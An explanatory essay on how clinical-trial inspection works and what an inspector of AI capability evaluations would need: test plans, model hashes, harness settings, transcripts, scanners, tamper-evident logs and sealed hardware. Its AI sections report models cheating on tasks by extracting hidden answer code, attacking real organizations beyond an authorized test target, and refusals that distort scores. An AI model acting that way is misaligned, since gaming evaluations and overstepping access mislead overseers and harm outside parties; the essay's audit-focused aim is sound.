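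The number of frauds that inspectors catch is a poor measure of whether inspection makes trial evidence more reliable. More inspections should catch more of the existing frauds but also discourage new ones, so the count could rise or fall even if inspection works well.

### China's order to check first

By 2015, many people doubted the data from Chinese drug trials, according to *China's drug clinical trial institution record-keeping system*. On 22 July that year the national regulator, then called the China Food and Drug Administration, listed 1,622 pending drug applications and ordered the companies behind them to check their own trial data before its inspectors did.

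*The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion of the clinical research coordinator's service fee*, a study of trial costs in China, describes the terms of the country's trial data inspections. A company that found a problem could withdraw its application. If it didn't withdraw and inspectors then found that the data were not authentic, the regulator would refuse all the company's applications for three years. A hospital that committed fraud would lose its qualification to run trials.

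This was a clever threat because companies knew much more about their own records than any inspector did. Suppose a company has ten equally valuable applications pending, and the charts for one trial are missing. It loses one application if it withdraws that one, but all ten if it goes ahead and fails the inspection. It should therefore withdraw if it thinks the chance of failing is more than about 10 percent.

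But an honest company whose hospital had lost the charts might withdraw its application, just as one that had invented patients might. Counting withdrawals therefore can't settle the dispute over whether China's problem was mainly fraud or mainly poor records. The distinction matters for punishment but matters less for the reliability of the evidence, since the regulator could not have verified the data in either case.

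It is also hard to tell whether later trials were better. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that sponsors discontinued about 60 percent of bioequivalence and pharmacokinetic studies (which measure how the body handles a drug) in 2016 and 2017, and credits the order with suppressing problems in such studies. The recorded reasons were commercial or strategic decisions and problems with the protocol. Some sponsors may have dropped studies they expected to fail an inspection, but the figure doesn't show whether the studies that continued were honest. A later review, *Quality problems of clinical trials in China*, found 54 papers describing problems in how trials were run, including problems with consent, data recording and the handling of adverse events. This suggests that some problems remained after the order, but a count of papers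 can't show whether they became rarer.

### What journal readers learn

Doctors and researchers mostly read about trials in journals, so they benefit from an inspection only if the journals report its findings. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) looked for FDA findings in journal articles. Seife and his students collected documents on 421 inspections that the FDA had classified as OAI, its most serious class. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that the team could identify only 101.

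Researchers had published results from 68 of these trials, and Seife could link a specific violation to 57 of them. In 22 of the 57, the FDA had cited someone for falsifying data or submitting false information. The 57 trials produced 78 articles, three of which mentioned the violations. Seife found no later correction or retraction that acknowledged the violations. For 59 of the 78 articles, inspectors had finished at least six months before publication, so there was usually time to mention what they had found.

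The sample is not representative, because it depends on which documents the FDA released and how heavily it redacted them. Some authors may also have left out the bad site's data without telling readers, which would protect the result. And an OAI for poor consent forms need not affect a trial's conclusions. Seife told HealthDay that his findings were no reason to doubt every drug in the medicine cabinet. Still, only three of the 78 articles mentioned the inspection findings, so journals can't have been a dependable source of them.

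Inspection can reveal that a trial is unreliable without correcting the published account of it. The clearest case is RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The FDA inspected 16 of its sites and classified eight as "official action indicated" (OAI), for problems that included discarded medical records and falsification. It decided that the whole trial was unreliable. The journal article on the trial's results never mentioned the inspections or their findings. By June 2015, according to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, 86 articles and six systematic reviews had cited it.

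Seife proposed that the FDA publish unredacted inspection findings and flag affected trials in the public registry, and that journals require authors to disclose the findings. According to The Rheumatologist, four years later he knew of no journal that had retracted the articles he named or warned its readers about them.

### One site in the apixaban trial

Even the FDA doesn't always act on what its inspectors find. ARISTOTLE was a large trial of apixaban (Eliquis), another blood thinner. A site in China had apparently altered patient records. Apixaban reduced deaths by a statistically significant amount, but the reduction was no longer significant when that site alone was excluded. The FDA's inspection office recommended excluding 23 other suspect Chinese sites too, and excluding all 24 made the result significant again.

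The result was so close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance that removing a few deaths from either group could move it across. It would have been fair to conclude that the evidence for fewer deaths was borderline with or without the Chinese data, but the label the FDA approved used the full data. One of the FDA's analysts complained in writing that the agency had handled similar problems this way before.

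The trial was then included in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. *Evaluation of the Inclusion of Studies Identified by the FDA* (Garmendia, Nassar Gorra and colleagues, 2019) recalculated 22 meta-analyses of apixaban without the affected trial. According to Clay Smith's summary of the original figures, the conclusions of 10 of the 22 changed, and 32 percent of all the individual analyses changed considerably. A 2020 correction, *Coding Errors in Study of Meta-analyses With Falsified Data in the Results*, raised the percentages but did not change the study's main conclusions.

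According to *Tainted Research Repeatedly Re-Used to Assess Drug Effectiveness* (Emery, 2019), the manufacturers, Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb, objected that the falsification was confined to one site, happened after the study report was complete and did not affect the result. If staff altered the charts only after the report was complete, the report's data could be genuine, but the site would no longer have trustworthy charts to prove it.

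A bigger problem is that removing a whole trial also removes the data from its honest sites. Suppose a meta-analysis has a p-value of 0.012, and the suspect trial supplies 60 percent of its patients. Even if every number in that trial were true and the remaining trials showed exactly the same benefit, removing it would raise the p-value to about 0.11, which is no longer significant. So Garmendia and colleagues show how much some reviews depended on ARISTOTLE, but not how many reached a wrong conclusion because of false data. Removing only the suspect sites would be a better test, but meta-analysts usually have only the published totals.

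### Does checking every entry change the result?

Source data verification is the comparison of submitted data with medical charts by a sponsor's monitors. Sponsors have often paid monitors to check every entry. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that this accounts for 25 to 40 percent of a trial's costs.

The managers of a British cancer trial with 533 patients at 75 hospitals decided late in the trial to check all the important data against the hospital records. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) makes a rare comparison between analyses of the data with and without the corrections.

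| Outcome | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival, hazard ratio | 1.18 (p = 0.068) | 1.18 (p = 0.064) |
| Time without the cancer progressing, hazard ratio | 1.29 (p = 0.005) | 1.30 (p = 0.003) |
| Tumor response, odds ratio | 2.45 (p = 0.0003) | 1.67 (p = 0.03) |

The monitors corrected 13 dates of death and found 29 deaths missing from the original data, but the errors were spread evenly between the two treatment groups and largely canceled out. Two of the dates had only the year wrong, one in each group. Researchers could have checked survival more cheaply from the national death register, which gave almost the same result.

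The apparent benefit in tumor response, by contrast, shrank considerably, mostly because the two datasets did not contain the same scans. Judging a scan is also more subjective than recording a death. An independent panel that reads all the scans without knowing which treatment each patient got would probably help more than further checks of forms.

The full check also failed to flag four patients whom the original data had already identified as ineligible. Site visits can miss fabrication too. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a European stroke trial in which one site fabricated data on 438 patients. Monitors who visited the site noticed nothing. Central checks of the data, a method that can also expose copied blood results, detected the fabrication first.

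Checking only the most important data items may be nearly as good as checking all of them. Fougerou‐Leurent, Laviolle and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 137,000 items, of which about 18,000 were key. Cochrane's review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* reports that checking only the key items left errors in about 1.5 percent of all the data, relative to the fully checked database. It also made more work for the data managers.

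### Randomized comparisons of monitoring

Some researchers have randomly assigned trial sites to more or less monitoring. These experiments test the sponsor's own checks, not inspection by a regulator, and a monitor, unlike a regulator, can't disqualify anyone or block a drug. But the experiments are the best controlled evidence on whether visiting sites to read their records improves a trial.

The German ADAMON study (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*) compared two kinds of monitoring in 11 academic trials, none of them high-risk. It assigned 104 sites to extensive monitoring, which checked every patient's data, and 109 to lighter monitoring, which concentrated on each trial's main risks. Independent auditors who didn't know which kind each site had received then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 of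 the sites.

The auditors found at least one major problem in the files of 62 percent of patients. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the odds of a major problem under lighter monitoring were 0.96 times those under extensive monitoring (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site and, at best, could have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by about 8 percentage points.

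Monitoring did fix some problems. Of 432 consent problems that monitors reported, 298 were resolved by the time of the audit. Among serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all, 18 percent remained unreported under extensive monitoring and 31 percent under lighter monitoring. But Brosteanu and colleagues found no sign that monitoring prevented new violations, since sites did not consistently do better with their later patients. They put much of the blame on needlessly complicated protocol rules, which monitors cannot fix by visiting sites.

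ADAMON provides little evidence about fraud. Most of its consent findings were about dates beside signatures, and academic doctors have less to gain from a favorable result than a drug company does. Every site also received some monitoring, so the study can't show what would happen without it.

A study within START, an international HIV treatment trial, came closer to that. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020) compared 99 sites that got a yearly visit with 97 that got none. Both groups also had central monitoring and did local checks. At the visited sites, 6.4 percent of participants had a violation or a late report of an important event, compared with 3.8 percent at the unvisited sites. Visits presumably didn't cause violations, so the difference suggests that unvisited sites had problems that nobody recorded. In ADAMON, by contrast,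 the same auditors checked both groups equally thoroughly.

No fraud was detected in either group in START. The visits cost over $2 million, or roughly $40,000 for each additional participant with a finding. The researchers judged the visits to be of limited value to the trial.

The French OPTIMON study also compared conventional monitoring with monitoring adjusted to each study's risk, and planned to enroll 1,800 patients, according to its registry entry on Veeva. Cochrane combined two large studies of this question, apparently ADAMON and OPTIMON. A major or critical problem was 1.03 times as likely with risk-based monitoring as with conventional monitoring (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane has moderate confidence that risk-based monitoring is no worse.

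It found much weaker evidence on whether central statistics can identify the sites that most need a visit. Two studies gave a risk ratio of 1.83 in favor of visits triggered this way, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55. This uncertainty matters because regulators rely on similar targeting.

### Is oversight too thin to deter?

Critics of inspection argue that a dishonest investigator has little to fear when the FDA visits about 1 percent of sites. In the Ketek case, Anne Kirkman Campbell's fine and repayment came to about $1.48 million, nine times the $163,000 she had received for enrolling patients. In purely financial terms, a penalty that large deters fraud only if the chance of getting caught is above 11 percent. At 1 percent, the expected penalty is about $15,000.

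An investigator's incentive to commit fraud also depends on the threat of prison and on how the FDA chooses sites. Kirkman Campbell's high enrollment put her chance of a visit far above 1 percent. An investigator who invents eight patients runs less risk but also earns less. A sponsor that falsifies a whole trial risks more than any single investigator, because inspectors usually visit several of the trial sites for a new brand-name drug and the company could lose the drug's approval. Inspection therefore probably deters sponsors more than clinics, though this is inferred from their incentives and has not been measured.

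Estimates of how common fraud is don't settle whether inspection makes trial evidence more reliable. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites an estimate that about 2 percent of researchers have been involved in misconduct. It also cites an analysis of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found false data in 44 percent of the trials that had data on individual participants. The FDA's Official Action Indicated (OAI) rate is far lower, but this does not show that inspection reduces false data in drug trials, because trials submitted to a journal differ from drug-company trials in funding and monitoring, and inspectors miss some false data.

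The usual reply to the critics is that a few dishonest sites don't matter much, because one site rarely changes the result of a large trial. Suppose a trial tests a useless blood-pressure tablet in 2,000 patients, half on placebo, at 100 sites of equal size. Patients' results have a standard deviation of 12 points. Each dishonest site reports that the tablet beats the placebo by 15 points.

| Dishonest sites | Average false benefit across the trial | Chance that the trial wrongly shows a significant benefit |
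|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.15 points | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.75 points | 29% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 80% |

The reply is correct for a single dishonest site of average size, which usually won't change the trial's outcome, although it nearly doubles the small chance of a false success. The reply doesn't hold if the dishonest site is very large, if the same people falsify data from many sites, as a contract research organization could, or if an honest result would be borderline, as with apixaban's effect on deaths.

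In a blinded trial, numbers invented by clinic staff tend to make the two groups look alike. This hurts a sponsor trying to show that a drug works, but helps one trying to show that a new drug is as safe as an old one.

Safety results are also more fragile because they often depend on a few cases. Suppose 14 people on a new drug suffer liver damage, compared with 4 in an equally large group on the old one. If the drugs were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. If one large site conceals four of the 14 cases, the count becomes 10 against 4. Equally safe drugs would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time, so reviewers could easily attribute the difference to chance.

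## What would an inspector of AI evaluations need to see?

An inspector would need enough records to trace a published score to every run behind it and recalculate it. Besides the transcripts, the inspector would need to know which model the developer tested, how it set up the test, what counted as success and which runs it left out. Most of these records have at least a rough counterpart in a clinical trial.

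| Record | What it should show | Nearest trial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Tasks, attempts, settings and pass mark, dated before the first run | Protocol and statistical plan |
| Model version | Exactly which model the developer tested, and whether it released the same one | Batch number of the trial drug |
| Harness | The model's tools, memory, limits and network connections | Measuring equipment and visit procedures |
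| Prompts and fine-tuning | How hard the developer tried to draw out the ability | Dose, roughly |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and safety training were active | None |
| Number of attempts | How many tries the model had at each task | Number of readings the nurse took |
| Transcripts | Every run in full, including failures | Charts and other source data |
| Scoring rules | What counts as solved, and who or what decides | Definition of the primary endpoint |
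| Discarded runs | Each run left out, with the reason and the person responsible | Excluded participants and missing readings |
| Compute log | Every job that ran, whether or not anyone reported it | Drug accountability records |

A drug will look weak if a company tests it at a tenth of the right dose, and a model will look weak if its developer tests it with a careless prompt, a problem that evaluators call under-elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in its research update *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would have raised it. A drug company wants its drug to look strong, but a developer testing for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score. An inspector should therefore ask how hard the developer tried to get a high one.

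The number of attempts matters for the same reason as the nurse's extra readings. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each try has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Both figures are correct, so a reported success rate can't be interpreted without knowing how many attempts it allowed.

### Which model took the test

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In its announcement, Meta credited the score to an "experimental chat version". The blogger Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this was not the model Meta had released.

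LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

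Meta's case looks more like poor labeling than fraud. Meta had not invented any results. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking got a different model from the one LMArena had ranked.

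A name is not enough to identify a model, so a developer could also record a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The hash is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. An inspector could then compare hashes to check whether the model on sale is the one that was tested for safety.

### Two harnesses, two scores

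ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

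| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the gap between them isn't due to the harness alone. The gap between harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. But the harness clearly mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra did better with no extra reasoning in one harness than with the maximum in the other.

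According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still about eight times Sol's score. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had shown how much the harness matters by retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and turning on compression, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

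ARC Prize regards both scores as valid. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with its maker's own features. ARC Prize now plans to report both, clearly labeled. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score is probably more relevant, because someone trying to misuse the model would choose the harness that worked best.

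### A test environment that wasn't sealed

Anthropic ran hacking tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

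Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company noticed the misconfiguration until July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found the three incidents, which involved six runs, within about a day of starting.

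The prompt, like a trial protocol, could show an inspector what should have happened but not what did. Somebody had to read the transcripts or the network logs to discover that the machines were online. Both existed, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that, apart from some high-risk tests, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1 percent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had about a 47 percent chance.

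The open connection was mainly a security problem, but the runs also show how a faulty environment can make a score unreliable. In four of the six runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. A failure in such a run is weak evidence of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved in principle, since a model may look for other ways in if the target is offline. An inspector should ask for the results of those checks.

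These runs also show why "safeguards off" is too vague a description. Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse but kept the models' safety training. It sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training and refuse less. A model that still has its safety training might score low because it refused tasks it could do.

Safeguards also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of runs of a new test, compared with 0 percent for Astra. An inspector would check whether both models ran under the same conditions, and how many times. If Astra ran only 20 times, its true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, while 300 runs would lower that limit to about 1 percent.

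### How to count a run in which the model cheated

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore published three estimates of Sol's time horizon.

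| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Trials face a similar problem. If Anna secretly took her husband's blood-pressure tablets as well, the statisticians could count her as a treatment failure, drop her from the analysis or accept her lower reading. They should decide which before they see the results, so that they can't choose whichever option suits the sponsor. METR had a standard method, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. For instance, when it left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

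METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. An inspector checking that conclusion would have to trace OpenAI's scores as well as METR's own runs.

A table of passes and failures would have hidden the cheating, so the inspector also needs the transcripts, including the model's reasoning if possible. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness carries from one request to the next, so its record of Astra's best runs is incomplete.

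### What developers record now

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, includes results from two tests of the model's ability to find unknown security flaws. System cards generally give scores, describe the methods and perhaps quote from transcripts. Like a clinical study report without the patient charts, they don't let an outsider recalculate a score. Developers can have good reasons to withhold transcripts. Anthropic promised to release one from its July incidents, with light redactions, but held back the others for the time being to protect the organizations that Claude had attacked. A regulator's inspector could read such records without publishing them.

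The underlying records can be very detailed. Inspect is an open-source program from UK AISI for running evaluations, and it writes a log for every task by default. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log has fields for:

- the names and versions of the task and the software, and whether anyone had changed the code without saving the change to its official history
- the model's name and settings, and any run in which another model took over
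- limits on time, cost and the amount of text, and any changes to them during the run
- the number of repeats, the scoring method, and each run's messages, events, errors and scores

If somebody corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log also keeps the old score and can record who changed it and why, much like the audit trail for Anna's blood pressure. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command for excluding runs from the results. The command rewrites the file but keeps each run's earlier score and transcript, and adds the author and reason. When an evaluation crashes, Inspect still writes a log, and a retry creates a new file rather than overwriting the old one. Another command exports the settings so somebody else can repeat the run.

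An Inspect log contains much of what an inspector would need, but it has gaps. By default, Inspect stores the raw exchange with the model only for the first few calls and for errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, though users can choose to keep every call. The log identifies the model by name, which may not be enough, as the Llama 4 case shows. It has no standard field for whether the developer had switched off the model's filters, though a user could add a note. Each log covers only one evaluation, so an inspector couldn't tell from it whether the developer ran the same test ten times and reported the best result. The developer also controls the log files and might be able to forge them.

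### Reading thousands of transcripts

An inspector can't read every transcript closely. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes producing thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. At two minutes a page, an inspector would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read 2,000 transcripts of 30 pages each.

Evaluators therefore use other AI models to read the transcripts first. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built to look for cheating. Three AI reviewers receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. An inspector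 using this method would need the intended solutions as well as the transcripts, since cheating is hard to recognize without knowing how the task was meant to be solved.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the experience of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others. In its example, a model attempted each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench ten times and scored lower than the researchers expected. When they read the logs of some failed attempts, they found that the model had sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway.

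A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals because models phrase them differently. The researchers then wrote instructions for an AI scanner to sort runs into four groups, from full effort to complete refusal. If a developer reported only the pass rate from such a test, the public might mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

Scanners also make mistakes. Some start doing the hacking task instead of grading it, and some report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring scanners to cite the relevant passage and comparing their answers with the judgments of people who haven't seen those answers. The sample people judge should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will know how much it misses.

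Even an imperfect scanner could save an inspector a great deal of time. Suppose the model cheated in 20 of the 2,000 runs, and the scanner catches 90 percent of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would flag about 58 runs, and the model would have cheated in 18 of them. The inspector could read those 58 runs in about 58 hours, but would miss the two cheating runs among the other 1,942.

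Methods for scanning logs are less settled than methods for inspecting a clinic. Dubois and colleagues write that much of the knowledge is in blog posts and internal reports, and that the field still lacks a standard approach. Until it has one, two inspectors could scan the same logs and reach different counts.

### Tracing a score back to its runs

Suppose a developer called Alder reports in a system card that its new model solved 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Alder has promised to add stronger safeguards before release if the score reaches 35 percent.

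The inspector starts with the test plan. It calls for 40 tasks with five attempts each, or 200 runs, and lets the model use up to 2 million tokens (small pieces of text) per run. Alder provides 200 logs, which show that the model succeeded in 60 runs, or 30 percent, as published.

The inspector then asks for the compute log, which lists 260 jobs. Alder finds the other 60 logs in a different folder.

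| Group | Runs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 200 | 60 |
| Crashed at the start | 20 | 0 |
| Set aside for "wrong settings" | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 260 | 88 |

The crashes look harmless, because each log contains an error message and Alder repeated the run. But the 40 runs set aside, which cover eight of the tasks, had the planned limit of 2 million tokens. The 200 reported runs had a limit of 500,000, so they are the ones with the wrong settings. With the lower limit, the model solved the same eight tasks in only 14 of 40 runs.

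There may be an innocent explanation. An engineer might have lowered the limit to save money after the first eight tasks, then repeated those tasks to make all the results comparable. If so, there should be a message or a budget from that week, and someone should have amended the plan.

Next, the inspector runs a scanner over the reported transcripts and reads the ones it flags. In six successful runs, the model found the answer in a file that the task's author forgot to delete. In 24 failed runs, the model refused to attempt the task. None of these 30 runs were on the eight tasks that Alder ran twice.

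| Calculation, with each row adding a change | Solved | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Count the six shortcuts as failures | 54 | 200 | 27% |
| Use the planned limit for the eight tasks | 68 | 200 | 34% |
| Leave out the 24 refusals | 68 | 176 | 39% |

Only the last score, 39 percent, is above 35 percent, and it depends on the assumption that the model would have solved the refused tasks as often as the others. But it may also be too low, because 32 of the tasks still have results only from the lower limit.

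The inspector can't tell from these logs whether the model should have triggered the stronger safeguards. But the published 30 percent comes from runs that departed from Alder's own plan, and the inspector could discover this only by comparing the 200 logs with the plan. To find out whether the safeguards should have been triggered, Alder would have to delete the forgotten answer file and repeat the other 32 tasks, a total of 160 runs, at the planned limit with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

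## Can records and compute logs kept by the developer be trusted?

The compute log listed 260 jobs, which is how the inspector found the 60 runs missing from Alder's score. But Alder also kept that log, and if an engineer had deleted the lines for those 60 runs, the two sets of records would have matched. Clinics in a drug trial keep their own charts, but a developer that runs its own tests may hold every copy of the results.

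Technology can partly make up for the lack of an outside copy. It can already show whether somebody altered a record after a certain date, and it is getting better at showing which model produced an answer. It is much worse at showing that the developer recorded everything.

### Hash chains and outside time stamps

In a hash chain, every entry in a log depends on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, describes a typical version. Each row has a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the software calculates from the other two and the row's contents. Suppose row 57 of Alder's log records a solved task, and somebody changes it to a failure. The row's hash no longer matches its contents. If the person recalculates that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 58.

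Alder could get around this by recalculating every hash from row 57 to the end, which a computer could do quickly. The new chain would be consistent, so someone outside Alder would need an earlier hash to compare it with to detect the rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log that stays under the operator's control still requires people to trust the operator.

Alder could therefore send its latest hash to an independent time-stamping service every hour. The service returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time, without learning anything about the log's contents. Alder could do the same with its test plan before the first run. The stamp would later show that the limit of 2 million tokens was in the plan before anyone had seen a result. Publishing the stamps is safer than keeping them private, because then anyone can see whether Alder stamped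 more than one version.

Tamper-evident logging is the most mature of the available techniques and adds the least overhead. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces its history through decades of work, including the public logs of website security certificates, which operate across the whole internet. Only the application to AI agents is new. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies it this way and aims to add less than a millisecond per recorded event.

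A hash chain protects only the entries someone added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) likewise treats completeness as a separate question from integrity, since a log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Audit trails in clinical trials can't reveal such events either.

Zhao's remedy is a second record from a different source. In one of Zhao's examples, an AI agent sends emails through a company gateway that keeps its own log, so an email missing from the agent's log still appears in the gateway's. If Alder rents its chips from a cloud company, that company's billing records could serve as the second record, but there may be no such record if Alder owns the chips.

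### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running evaluations there:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The environment starts from published software. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and the developer and the evaluator each check it.
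3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test, both encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
4. The environment runs the test and calculates one overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

Anyone can then confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. If the developer also runs its public service in such an environment, a user can check that each reply comes from the tested model. That would have prevented the confusion over which version of Llama 4 Maverick the leaderboard had ranked.

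However, only the overall result leaves the environment. An inspector could not tell from that result whether the model had refused 24 tasks or found a forgotten answer file, unless the test code had counted such cases. Developers and evaluators would also have to agree on a way to release the transcripts, at least to the inspector.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

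| | Sealed environment on ordinary processors | Same model, uncompressed, on a graphics chip (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Most of the difference in speed comes from the processors, since the model generated only 2.04 tokens per second even with the same number of processor cores and no sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary test. The lower score is a separate problem, because the signed result applies to the compressed model. Their protocol lets the hardware certify which original model the compressed version came from, but not that the two have the same abilities.

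Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in hardware of this kind. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but the model and the test questions could then leak from more places.

Larger models have since run in sealed hardware. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on Intel's version and also tested GPUs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the idea to AI systems that score grant applications, adding a trusted time stamp and a hash of the submitted file. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on similar tools, but to protect model weights and users' data rather than to certify test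 scores. The technique is past the first prototype, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model spread over many chips.

### Proving a score mathematically

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in any hardware maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of proof that lets someone show that a calculation was correct while keeping part of the input secret, in this case the model's weights.

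The developer first publishes a hash of the weights. It then runs the test as usual and generates a proof for each answer, showing that a model with those weights gives that answer to that question. It bundles the proofs with the score, and anyone can check them without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. If a customer later doubts a reply from the public service, the developer can generate another proof to show that the reply came from the same model.

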